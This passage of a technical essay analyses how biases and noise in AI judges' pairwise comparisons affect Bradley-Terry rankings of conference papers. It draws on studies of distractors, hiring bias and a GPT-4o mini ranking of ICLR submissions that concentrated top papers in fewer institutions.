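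With 838 comparisons, the bias is only 1.4 times the standard error of one paper's score, too small to prove anything about that paper. It is much easier to detect across many papers. If 100 papers each entered the ranking in two versions, one with a famous university and one without, the average difference between versions would have a standard error of about 0.01 logits with 838 comparisons per version. With 10 comparisons per version, it would be 0.09, almost as large as the bias.

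Three human reviews are about as noisy as the first row of the table. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that at ICLR 2027, the variance among reviews of the same paper was 4.21 times the variance between papers. Averaging three reviews reduces this ratio to about 1.4, which corresponds to roughly 12 comparisons per paper when τ is 0.5. If human reviewers and an AI judge had the same bias relative to the quality spread, the bias would move papers further in a ranking built from hundreds of AI comparisons than in one built from three human reviews, because the AI ranking has less noise to dilute it.

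Noise is still undesirable. The share of all pairs that random error alone puts in the wrong order is arccos(τ/√(τ² + σ²))/π, with the angle in radians. This is 29% with 10 comparisons per paper and 4% with 838. Extra comparisons remove far more mistakes than they add through the bias, but a growing share of the remaining mistakes goes against the same papers.

Extra comparisons also don't remove a judge's stable preferences, which seem to differ greatly between judges. Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate the same papers, and the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

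## Sparse and selective pairings

A conference with 7,158 papers has 25.6 million pairs, and one the size of ICLR 2027 has 818 million, so a judge can compare only a small share of them. A bias that adds the same number of logits in every comparison shifts the scores by that same amount, whichever pairs the judge sees. If the bias appears in only some comparisons, the fit can enlarge or shrink it, depending on what other evidence links the papers.

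### How one changed verdict spreads

When a verdict changes, the scores have to move until each paper's expected wins match its actual wins again. A small change in the gap between papers i and j changes i's chance of winning by pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) times as much, so for every paper

change in wins of i ≈ sum over j of nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) × (Δθᵢ − Δθⱼ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. Solving these equations for all papers together gives

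Δθ ≈ L⁺Δw

Δw lists the change in each paper's wins, and Δθ lists the resulting changes in score. The graph Laplacian L is a matrix of the weights nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), with each paper's total weight on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's weight off the diagonal. L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which has no ordinary inverse because adding the same constant to every score leaves every win probability unchanged.

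In *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, Chen (2023) derives the main part of a ranking's random error from the same expression, replacing Δw with chance deviations in the verdicts. Chen also explains the expression as an electrical circuit. Each compared pair is a wire, which conducts better if the pair is compared more often or is more evenly matched. Turning a loss into a win feeds current in at the new winner and draws it out at the new loser. The resulting voltages are the changes in score.

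A changed verdict has only a local effect if the papers are well connected. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) shows that, in that case, the resistance between two papers depends almost entirely on how many comparisons each has. For even matches, reversing one verdict between two papers widens the gap between them by about 0.01 logits if each has 838 comparisons, and by about 0.8 logits if each has 10.

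A single result can shift ratings much more when papers are poorly connected. Suppose a judge makes thousands of comparisons within each of two groups of 500 papers, but only 20 between the groups, all of them even matches. The link between the groups has a weight of 20 × 0.25 = 5, so one extra win for one side moves the groups apart by about 1/5 = 0.2 logits, or 35 Elo points. Calculated exactly, 11 wins out of 20 is a 55% win rate, which also gives 0.20 logits.

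The size of the groups does not affect this result, because comparisons within a group contain no information about how it compares with the other group. If both groups have the same distribution of quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, that single verdict lifts an average paper past about 78 of the 500 papers in the other group. A conference that compared papers mostly within sub-fields could create links this weak between sub-fields.

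Even when only a few comparisons link two groups of papers, the fit does not enlarge a constant bias. But a quirk that affects only those linking comparisons is dangerous, because it shifts a whole group relative to the other. Chance also makes the gap between the groups uncertain, with a standard error of 0.45 logits, more than twice the effect of one extra win.

### When the judge compares only close papers

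An efficient schedule avoids pairing papers of very different quality, because the results are easy to predict. But if a bias is strongest when papers are close in quality, this schedule will select the most biased comparisons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each paper in a long list is 0.2 logits better than the next, and that papers from famous and little-known universities alternate. The judge favours the famous university by 1.1 logits, but only when the two papers are next to each other in the list. This strong bias would raise a 50% chance of winning to 75%. No one seems to have measured whether affiliation bias is concentrated in comparisons between papers of similar quality.

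If the judge compares only papers one or two places apart, the full bias enters the scores. Papers two places apart belong to the same group, so only comparisons between immediate neighbours help to place one group against the other, and each of these favours the famous university by 1.1 logits. Raising the whole famous group by 1.1 logits fits every win rate exactly. At 0.2 logits per place, that shift equals 5.5 places, so each famous paper passes the three rivals that were one, three and five places above it, and each of the other papers drops three places.

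If the judge compares every pair equally often, the bias still gives each famous paper about half an extra win against its two neighbours. But the judge also compares the paper, without bias, with rivals three, five, seven and more places away. Weighted by p(1 − p), the two biased comparisons are only a fifth of the evidence about how the paper compares with the other group. A lead of 0.20 logits for the famous group accounts for the extra half win, so each famous paper gains about one place, just enough to draw level with the neighbour above.

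| Pairs that the judge compares | Famous group's gain, logits | Gain in places |
|---|---|---|
| One or two places apart | 1.10 | 5.5 |
| Up to three places apart | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| Up to five places apart | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| Up to ten places apart | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| All pairs | 0.20 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra places, but reducing random error takes a wider range. When the judge compares only nearby papers, the score gap between two distant ones depends on a long chain of comparisons, whose resistances add up. Chen shows that this stops mattering once the range is about the square root of the number of items, or roughly 85 places for 7,158 papers.

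Selective pairing can also reduce a bias. If the judge favoured papers from famous universities only when the two papers were at least three places apart, comparing only papers closer than that would remove the effect.

### Pairing by current scores

The example assumes that the schedule follows the papers' true order, which is unknown in any real system. An adaptive system pairs papers by their current scores, which already include the bias.

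In the example, this partly corrects the ranking. Once the famous papers have gained 1.1 logits, the papers ranked closest to them are really five and seven places better. The judge has no bias in these comparisons, and a famous paper wins only 27% of those against papers five places better and 20% of those against papers seven places better. Adding a second batch of comparisons, the same size as the first but paired by the new ranking, cuts the famous group's lead from 1.10 logits to 0.56, which is equivalent to 2.8 places.

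Further rounds barely reduce the lead, which settles near 0.53. At that point, each famous paper again has one true neighbour among its nearest rivals, so the bias returns as fast as the fairer comparisons remove it. A constant bias would not shrink at all, because it would help the paper just as much against its new, stronger rivals.

For their Moon experiment, Xu, Zeng and colleagues designed a more targeted adaptive rule that picks the comparison that should most reduce uncertainty about which answers belong in the top five. It outperformed methods that ignore that boundary. A conference could use a similar rule near its acceptance line, but this would concentrate comparisons on closely matched papers, where a bias like the one in the example is strongest.

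### Tournaments with AI judges

Researchers already use AI judges in Swiss-style tournaments, which pair competitors with similar results so far. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, ranks 150 documents this way. The first round pairs documents at random, and each later round matches those with the closest win counts while avoiding rematches. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes Swiss-style pairing as adaptive sorting. It uses win totals only to choose the pairs, then calculates Elo ratings from the detailed win rates.

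*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) is the closest test on conference papers. GPT-4o mini compared the titles and abstracts of 232 ICLR 2025 submissions under two schedules. One used random pairs fixed in advance, about ten comparisons per paper, and updated Elo ratings after each result. The other was an eight-round Swiss tournament. The random schedule's ranking had a correlation of 0.410 with human scores. The Swiss ranking's correlation was 0.080, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

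Huang and Zhou suggest that Swiss pairing may have formed local clusters that don't combine into a reliable overall ranking. This would fit the neighbour-pairing example, but the experiment does not isolate pairing as the cause. The Swiss tournament ranked papers by their win, tie and loss records, which ignore opponent strength. A paper that keeps winning meets stronger opponents, so its record understates its quality. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same results would correct for this.

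Their other results are also less clear. With two other models as judges, the Swiss ranking agreed slightly better with human scores than the Elo ranking, though all four correlations were 0.14 or lower. GPT-4o mini ranked all 11,513 scored submissions. Once each method rejected the right share of papers, the two were equally poor at predicting which papers human reviewers would score above the acceptance threshold. *PsychePass* (2026) ranks language models on their skill as therapists. Its four-round Swiss tournament produced a ranking that closely matched the one from comparing every pair.

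Ranking by records also produces large ties. In the 14-round tournament with 11,513 papers, only 23 different records occurred, and the largest tied group had 2,404 papers. One changed verdict moves a paper into a different group and can move it past hundreds of others, much as a small shift across a rounding boundary does with hard ratings.

Random schedules with few comparisons are unstable too. Huang and Zhou calculated Elo ratings for the full set of papers after 15 comparisons per paper and again after 25. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.811, even though the second included every comparison from the first. Huang and Zhou attribute the difference largely to which pairs were randomly drawn. Elo updates may add to it, because they give recent results more weight than a Bradley-Terry fit would.

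None of these tournaments varied the authors' affiliations, so they show how pairing can affect a ranking's accuracy but not how it affects bias.

### Removing the most influential votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a Bradley-Terry leaderboard.

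Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimate each vote's influence with the same kind of first-order response as in the network formula. Removing a loss helps a model by the win probability the fit gave it in that match. A loss in an even match counts as 0.5 and a loss by a 95% favourite counts as 0.95, so upsets have the most influence.

The method compares a model inside the top group with one outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest. It removes the votes that do most to keep the first model ahead, then refits the whole ranking to check that the order changes. Every reversal it reports is therefore real, but it can miss some, because several votes may matter together without any of them seeming important alone.

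On Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top model. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, and removing them lifted it above GPT-4-1106-preview. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two was originally first, but removing a model's losses can only raise it. When the researchers showed GPT-5.1 the answers from the two matches, it picked the losing answer both times.

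| Data | Judge | Votes removed to change the top place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was far more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it has expert judges and better questions. The number of models also explains part of the difference in percentages. If votes are spread evenly, 60% of them involve at least one of the top two models on MT-bench, which has only six models, compared with 9% on a leaderboard with 45. This could account for a factor of about seven, but the human-judged results for the two leaderboards differ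 by a factor of nearly 800.

Wider score margins make the top rank harder to change. When Huang and colleagues deleted every match involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, changing the top place required removing 38 votes instead of two. When they deleted every match involving the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63.

AI-judged rankings were not consistently more fragile than human-judged rankings. On Chatbot Arena, the human-judged rankings were slightly more fragile at four of the five cutoffs tested, which ranged from first place to the top 20. On MT-bench, the AI-judged rankings were more fragile at every cutoff.

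These are worst cases. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena (about 575), the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. On all the other datasets, first place never changed.

A judge's bias differs from both kinds of removal because it pushes many comparisons in the same direction. Suppose papers A and B each have 1,000 evenly matched comparisons with a broad mix of rivals, and A leads B by 0.01 logits. Removing about five of B's losses would erase the lead. So would a bias of 0.01 logits towards B, which adds an average of 2.5 wins to B's total. With 10,000 comparisons each, erasing the same lead would require removing about 50 losses, but the same 0.01-logit bias would still erase it.

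If removing a tiny share of votes reverses the order of two papers, their scores are usually close, and a small constant bias could reverse them too. Removing votes can't show whether the judge has such a bias or which paper it favours. Examining the influential votes is also a poor way to detect one, because they tend to be wins by the lower-ranked paper, while a constant bias changes the most verdicts between evenly matched papers.

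A ranking can also pass the test and still be unfair. If a judge strongly favoured famous universities in every comparison, it could put their papers so far ahead that no small set of votes would change the order.

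## Whether judges are more biased when they compare two texts

Many systems skip ratings and ask the judge which of two papers is better. If comparing papers makes the judge rely more on irrelevant features, the bias is already larger before anyone fits a Bradley-Terry model. Two studies conclude that comparison does increase this reliance, but part of their evidence depends on how often ratings and comparisons each produce ties.

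### Rewriting the losing answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested three "distractors", features that make an answer more appealing without making it better: an assertive tone, wordiness and flattery. The judges were two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They either rated single answers from 1 to 7 or compared two answers in both orders, with ties allowed.

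In the main experiment, a judge first chose between two answers to an MT-Bench question. The researchers then had another language model rewrite the losing answer with one of the distractors, without changing its facts or mistakes, and asked the judge again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly, but in about 9% when it rated them separately. These figures were nearly the same for all three distractors. Larger judges were not more resistant overall. Llama 3.3 70B changed its preference in 38% of direct comparisons, and Llama 3.2 3B in 33%.

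A second experiment used 400 instructions with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie. Depending on the judge, rating each answer separately produced a tie in 85% to 93% of these cases, while comparing the two directly produced one in only 2% to 7%.

### Answers designed to mislead

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) made the same claim earlier, using a different test. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. In one pair, the instruction asks for one example of artificial intelligence, and the misleading answer lists nine applications. The table shows how often four judges agreed with people on these pairs and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench.

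| Judge | Adversarial, single ratings | Adversarial, direct comparison | Ordinary, single ratings | Ordinary, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Single ratings are more accurate on the adversarial pairs, while direct comparison is more accurate on the ordinary ones. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell to 63.0% when it was asked to explain its reasoning before choosing. For a fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives the accuracy in direct comparison as 48.6% in one place and 61.4% in another. The second figure is the same as its accuracy with single ratings.

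Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge comparing two answers focuses on their visible differences, as an interviewer might prefer the more fluent of two candidates for an engineering job. They read 100 of the judge's explanations for wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose, so it had given the flaw too little weight rather than missed it.

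Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each answer in writing without seeing the other, then compare the two answers using both assessments. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, equal to its accuracy with single ratings. When the judge wrote separate assessments but could see both answers, accuracy was only 68.7%, so the benefit came from assessing each answer in isolation and not from the extra text. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1% and left GPT-4o's almost unchanged.

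Both studies used judges from 2024 or earlier, and the disadvantage of direct comparison shrinks as judges improve. On adversarial pairs, it is 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 for GPT-4o mini, 5 for GPT-4 and 2 for GPT-4o. The trend may not hold for other features, but it is a reason not to apply the older figures to current models.

### How much of the gap comes from ties

When a judge rates two answers separately, they can tie even if the judge slightly prefers one, because the scale may be too coarse to show the difference. In a direct comparison, the judge has to choose the tie option over both answers, so even a slight preference can produce a winner.

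This difference alone can create a large gap in flip rates. Suppose a distractor adds 0.6 points to an answer's soft rating, and the hard rating is the soft rating rounded to a whole number. The hard rating then rises by at most one point, so an answer that was losing can tie but not win, and the flip rate is zero. Now suppose the judge has the same bias but compares answers directly and always picks the one that seems better. Its preference flips whenever the original lead was below 0.6 points. If apparent quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, that happens in 33% of pairs.

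It is unclear whether this explains Tripathi and colleagues' result, because it is unclear how they calculated their ratings. They describe the score as a whole number from 1 to 7, but also say that they weighted the possible scores by their token probabilities, which would make it a soft rating. They define a tie as two identical scores, and soft ratings of differently worded answers almost never match to many decimal places. In the affiliation audit, even ratings rounded to two decimals tied in only about 5% of comparisons for Ministral 8B. Their tie rate of 85% to 93% therefore suggests rounding, unless the judges put nearly all their probability on a single score. They don't mention rounding or explain which answer counted as the loser when two ratings tied at the start.

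Another of their results is harder to attribute to ties. They paired an answer that followed all the formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made only the worse answer assertive. In direct comparisons, the judges then picked the better answer much less often, especially when the worse one broke only one or two rules. With single ratings, accuracy hardly changed, even though ties counted as errors. Rounding would not produce this pattern if the two formats had the same bias and the same ability to detect broken rules.

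Ties don't explain the adversarial results of Jeong and colleagues either. People had picked a winner in every pair, and the single ratings were soft ratings on a five-point scale, which rarely tie. On the ordinary MT-Bench pairs, however, they used hard ratings and allowed ties, which probably explains much of why single ratings did poorly there. They also tested 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench-Chat, with soft ratings and no ties. Direct comparison was still more accurate, but for GPT-4o the gap was only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 17.1 on MT-Bench. The two collections differ in difficulty, so ties may not account for the whole change.

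### From flip rates to ranks

A higher flip rate doesn't necessarily mean more distortion in a ranking, which depends on the ratio of bias to quality spread, c/τ. If neither format produced ties and apparent quality were normally distributed, flip rates of 35% and 9% would correspond to biases of 0.64 and 0.16 standard deviations. That would be a fourfold difference in c/τ. With ties, the flip rates can even point the wrong way, as in this invented example:

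| | Single ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.5 points | 0.6 logits |
| Quality spread | 1 point | 2 logits |
| Ratio of bias to spread | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Preferences that flip | 0% on hard ratings | 17% |

A ranking by soft rating would be more distorted here than one from direct comparisons, although no preference flipped on hard ratings.

The rewriting experiment also lacks a control. Making an answer assertive changes its wording as well as its tone, and the researchers report no neutral rewrite to show how often a change of wording alone flips a preference. They recorded the judge's probabilities for each verdict but published only the verdicts, so readers can't tell whether a flip was a move from 49% to 51% or from 10% to 90%.

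The adversarial pairs are better evidence about c/τ, because the judge errs when the appeal of the worse answer outweighs the difference in quality. GPT-4o mini erred in 32% of direct comparisons and 22% of rating comparisons. But these pairs deliberately contain a strong distraction. On ordinary pairs, direct comparison better separated good answers from bad ones, which would increase τ. A ranking of conference papers depends on both effects, and neither study measured both on the same texts.

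Tripathi and colleagues tested rankings by having Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B judge six language models. They converted ratings of single answers into wins and losses, calculated Elo scores from these and from direct comparisons, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. In the published results for the Llama judge, those models rose sharply in the ranking from direct comparisons and less in the ranking from ratings. But the ranking from ratings had initially placed GPT-4 in the bottom three, below the much weaker Alpaca-13B. The ratings may therefore have both a small bias and a small quality spread, in which case the bias could still be large relative to the spread.

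### Newer judges

The difference in tie rates also appears in a more recent model. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot replies, both by rating each reply from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The ratings tied in 59.8% of pairs, partly because the model used only about 20 different scores. The direct comparisons tied in 3.9%, although the prompt allowed ties.

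Most of the extra decisions were correct. GPT-5's ratings tied in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed, and direct comparison agreed with the reference scores in 78.5% of them. Accuracy ranged from 66% when the quality gap was small to 94% when it was large. Tripathi and colleagues, by contrast, had deliberately made the answers equal, so picking any winner was a mistake. When quality differs, direct comparison recovers information lost in ties, as soft ratings do. Landesberg did not test distractors, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias comes with that information.

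In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) argues that direct comparison can overstate the evidence for a difference. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times by rating and 50 times by direct comparison. The average ratings of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges usually picked a winner. The ratings may understate the differences, however, because both answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for their ratings to differ. The verdicts also varied randomly when the prompt and answers stayed the same, with an average of 13.6% going against the judge's own majority. Tripathi and colleagues avoid this variation by reading the token probabilities directly, but a flip rate from single sampled verdicts would include it.

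Direct comparison has not shown the advantage in quality on conference papers that it has on chatbot replies. In Huang and Zhou's test, GPT-4o mini's single ratings agreed with human scores about as well as its Elo ranking did, with correlations of 0.422 and 0.410. The single ratings were much coarser, and 87 of the 232 papers tied for the highest rating. But averaging five ratings per paper, which took as many model calls as the comparisons, raised the correlation from 0.396 in a single run to 0.482. So if comparing papers does increase a judge's bias, it may not order them well enough to make up for it. Huang and Zhou did not check whether either format favoured particular groups of authors.

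### When the candidate's identity changes

No one seems to have varied a paper's author in both side-by-side comparisons and separate ratings. The closest experiments are about hiring. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, an advantage of 0.28 logits or 48 Elo points. When they rated the same CVs separately from 1 to 10, they gave women an average of 8.65 and men 8.61, according to Rozado's 2025 preprint of the study. Rozado calls this difference negligible and argues that side-by-side comparison reveals biases that separate ratings hide.

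Ties could explain the whole contrast. Suppose the models gave whole-number ratings, two different CVs received the same rating 71% of the time, and the rest differed by one point. An average difference of 0.04 points would then mean that women won 16.5% of all rating comparisons and lost 12.5%. They would have won 56.9% of the comparisons that had a winner, the same share as in the direct comparisons. The paper doesn't give the tie rate, so this example shows only that the two results are compatible with the same underlying preference.

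Rozado's standardized effect size of 0.09 can't be used to predict changes in rank either. Judging by the reported t-value and the number of ratings, it appears to be the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences between paired ratings. Predicting changes in rank would require comparing the average difference with how much ratings vary between CVs.

Direct comparison also adds an order effect. The models picked the first CV 63.5% of the time, an advantage of 0.55 logits, about twice the effect of gender. Averaging over both orders largely cancels this. Single ratings can also have an order effect when the prompt lists a description for each possible score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a description's position in the list affected the ratings of six judges on four datasets.

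The other hiring study found no sign that comparisons generally amplify identity bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names and added languages, hobbies and other details that suggested one of four ethnic groups and a gender. Eighteen models compared each version with the original résumé and also rated every version from 1 to 100. In the comparisons, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. In the ratings, the share of jobs in which a group reached the top score differed by 6.3 points. When the models had to explain their decisions, both gaps were 7.2 points. These percentages measure different things, so similar gaps don't prove that the biases were equal.

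Tan and colleagues also report an average deviation from ideal of 0.70 for ratings and 0.20 for comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two ideals were different. The ideal for comparisons was an even split, while the ideal for ratings required every group to reach the top score for every job, which a difference of one point out of 100 can be enough to prevent. The 0.20 means that the average win rate against the plain résumé was about 10 percentage points away from 50%, which is more than the gap between the most and least favoured groups. As in the audits of author affiliation, adding any personal details could matter more than which group they suggested.

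## The Bradley-Terry ranking of conference papers by GPT-4o mini

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a full-scale test when they ranked 7,158 ICLR 2024 submissions using GPT-4o mini's comparisons. The top-ranked papers came from fewer institutions than the papers humans selected, although the prompt did not include the authors' names. Several explanations fit this result, and some involve no bias towards institutions.

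### How the ranking works

Each call to the model compares two submissions chosen at random. The prompt contains the title, abstract, captions and main text of each paper. It tells the model to act as an area chair (a senior reviewer who recommends which papers to accept), briefly assess both papers, and then select only one.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, so it always picked the most probable next token, and fitted an ordinary hard Bradley-Terry model to its verdicts. For ICLR 2024, they made 3 million calls, which cost about $1,350 in total. They then filled each level of acceptance (talk, spotlight or poster) with as many papers as the human organisers had.

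Because the pairs are random and each paper has about 838 comparisons, the ranking nearly matches the order of the papers' win rates. If the ranking favours certain institutions, most of that preference must come from the judge's verdicts.

### Citations and agreement with human reviewers

Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of a selection by how often other researchers later cited the accepted papers.

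| Method of selection | Average citations per accepted paper |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Bradley-Terry ranking | 20.0 |
| The same ranking, with human acceptance numbers for each field | 19.0 |
| Human decisions | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, ratings | 11.4 |
| Random choice | 8.6 |

With 1,000 comparisons, which can involve at most 2,000 of the 7,158 papers, the ranking did little better than random choice. It improved steadily up to about 100,000 comparisons and more slowly after that. Two other judges also beat the ratings from GPT-4o mini, with averages of 18.3 citations for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16.8 for Claude 3 Haiku.

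For the ratings, GPT-4o mini wrote three separate reviews of each paper and then combined them into one rating from 1 to 10. Most papers received a 6 or a 7, which left little basis for choosing among them. This method needs only four calls per paper, or about 29,000 in total, while the ranking used about 100 times as many, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons are better than ratings for the same amount of computation.

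Huang and Zhou tested this more directly with the same model, although it read only titles and abstracts. When they accepted every paper with a score of at least 6, ratings seemed almost useless, because they rejected only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. When each method instead rejected the correct share of papers, ratings agreed with the human scores better than an Elo ranking did (0.112 versus 0.079, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Ratings also needed fewer calls per paper, 3 compared with 12.5. Huang and Zhou conclude that the ranking's apparent advantage came from where its scores fell relative to the threshold, not from ordering the papers better.

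Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. A single paper with 1,500 citations would account for the whole difference in citations between the ranking and human decisions. Zhang and colleagues note that citations also depend on visibility and established reputations. If papers from famous institutions attract more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere, a ranking that favours those institutions will look better on this measure. The citation result may therefore partly reflect the ranking's preference for famous institutions.

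In Huang and Zhou's sample, human scores predicted citations much better than GPT-4o mini did. Among 126 papers, the correlation with citations was 0.57 for human scores, 0.31 for the model's Elo ranking and 0.24 for its ratings. Among accepted papers, neither the model's ranking nor its ratings correlated significantly with citations.

The scores in Zhang and colleagues' ranking correlated only weakly with average human ratings, at 0.27 for ICLR 2023 and 0.24 for ICLR 2024. Accepting papers by this ranking would have kept 41% of those that humans accepted in 2024. Zhang and colleagues call this roughly equal to the agreement between two human committees in a NeurIPS 2021 experiment, where the second committee accepted 48% of the papers that the first had accepted.

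That comparison makes the model look better than it was because it ignores agreement by chance. ICLR 2024 accepted 31% of its submissions, so a random selection would have included about 31% of the human choices, and the ranking was only 10 percentage points above that. NeurIPS 2021 accepted about a quarter of its papers, so the second committee was more than 20 points above chance. Agreement was also low for the top papers. Of the 86 papers that humans chose for talks, the ranking placed 6 among the talks and 41 among the rejections.

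### More papers from fewer institutions

Zhang and colleagues then looked at the first authors' institutions for papers in the highest tier. The percentages in the table are theirs, and the numbers of papers are calculated from those percentages and the size of each tier.

| | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the highest tier | 89 | 86 |
| From ten institutions, AI ranking | 43.8% (39 papers) | 37.2% (32 papers) |
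| From ten institutions, human decisions | 27.0% (24 papers) | 26.7% (23 papers) |

The gaps amount to 15 and 9 papers. If the human and AI selections were independent samples, chance would produce a gap of at least 15 papers about 2% of the time and a gap of at least 9 about 14% of the time. This is only a rough test, because the two selections share some papers and the ten institutions were probably the most successful in each list.

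Zhang and colleagues also calculated Gini coefficients, which are 0 when every institution has the same number of papers and approach 1 when a single institution has nearly all of them. The coefficient was higher for the AI ranking than for human decisions at every conference they studied, which makes the pattern more convincing. The differences were largest at the two ICLR conferences, so the percentages in the table describe the most extreme cases.

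A Gini coefficient measures concentration, not prestige, so it would rise just as much if ten little-known universities took the extra places. Zhang and colleagues describe the favoured institutions as prestigious, but they do not name them or compare them with a league table. They also do not report how many papers the ten institutions submitted, so we cannot tell whether the AI ranking gave these institutions more than their share or human reviewers gave them less.

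A small difference in scores can produce gaps this large. If scores are normally distributed and the same ten institutions account for both percentages, their papers would need to score only about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the AI ranking than in the human one for ICLR 2024, and about 0.3 higher for ICLR 2023. The effect is large because the highest tier contains fewer than 2% of the papers.

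The audits of author affiliation found a bias of 5% to 11% of a standard deviation in GPT-4o mini's ratings. By the same calculation, a bias of that size would raise the ten institutions' share from 26.7% to between 29% and 33%. So the measured bias would explain only part of the increase to 37.2%, even if the prompt had named the institutions.

### What could cause the concentration

The prompt included no names, so the judge could favour an institution only by identifying it some other way or by favouring something its papers have in common.

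The text itself may have revealed some institutions. Zhang and colleagues downloaded the papers from OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews, but do not say whether they used the anonymous submissions or the final versions. Final versions of accepted papers often include acknowledgements and links to code, which could identify a laboratory if they remained in the extracted text.

GPT-4o mini may also have memorized some papers. According to OpenAI, its training data extend to October 2023. By then, the decisions for ICLR 2023 had been public for months, but those for ICLR 2024 were not yet public. The concentration was greater for ICLR 2023, as we would expect if the model had memorized papers, but two conferences are too few to test this explanation.

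The judge's preferences among research fields are a stronger candidate because they are large. The table compares the shares of ICLR 2024 papers accepted under human review and under the ranking.

| Field | Human decisions | AI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 32% | 56% |
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% |
| Optimization | 31% | 12% |
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% |

Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same pattern for ICLR 2023, where the ranking accepted 10% of learning theory papers and humans accepted 43%. They suggest that the model may have been trained on more applied writing, or may have difficulty following mathematical arguments.

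If scores in each field are normally distributed with the same spread, the drop for learning theory in 2024 corresponds to about 1.2 standard deviations, more than ten times the affiliation bias measured in the same model. An institution that does a lot of robotics and little theory would gain many places in this ranking even if the judge had no affiliation bias.

Zhang and colleagues could have checked this, because they also built a version of the ranking that accepted as many papers in each field as humans did. If the concentration had largely disappeared in that version, differences between fields would be the likely cause. But they analyzed institutions using the version without this control.

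The ranking also favoured papers on familiar topics. Zhang and colleagues converted each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured its distance from the most similar abstract at the same conference. Papers in the ranking's highest tier were closer to their nearest neighbours than papers in the human reviewers' highest tier. The difference was statistically significant at three of the five conferences. This may be a bias against new ideas, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but it could also follow from the ranking's preference for certain fields, if papers in those fields tend to resemble each other more. Popular topics may also be the ones that large laboratories work on most.

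Large laboratories can also afford bigger experiments and more careful editing. A judge that rewards these features will favour those laboratories' papers even without knowing who wrote them. This counts as bias if the features don't make a paper better. A larger experiment may provide stronger evidence, but polished writing may only make weak evidence look strong.

Finally, part of the concentration could come from noise in the human decisions. If some institutions submit better papers on average, random error in human reviews hides some of their advantage. A ranking with 838 comparisons per paper has much less random error. Suppose ten institutions submit 14% of all papers, their papers are better by half a standard deviation, and human reviews are as noisy as Arbuzov and colleagues estimate for ICLR 2027. The ten institutions would have about 27% of the highest tier under human decisions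 and about 36% in a ranking without noise, even though neither the decisions nor the ranking is biased.

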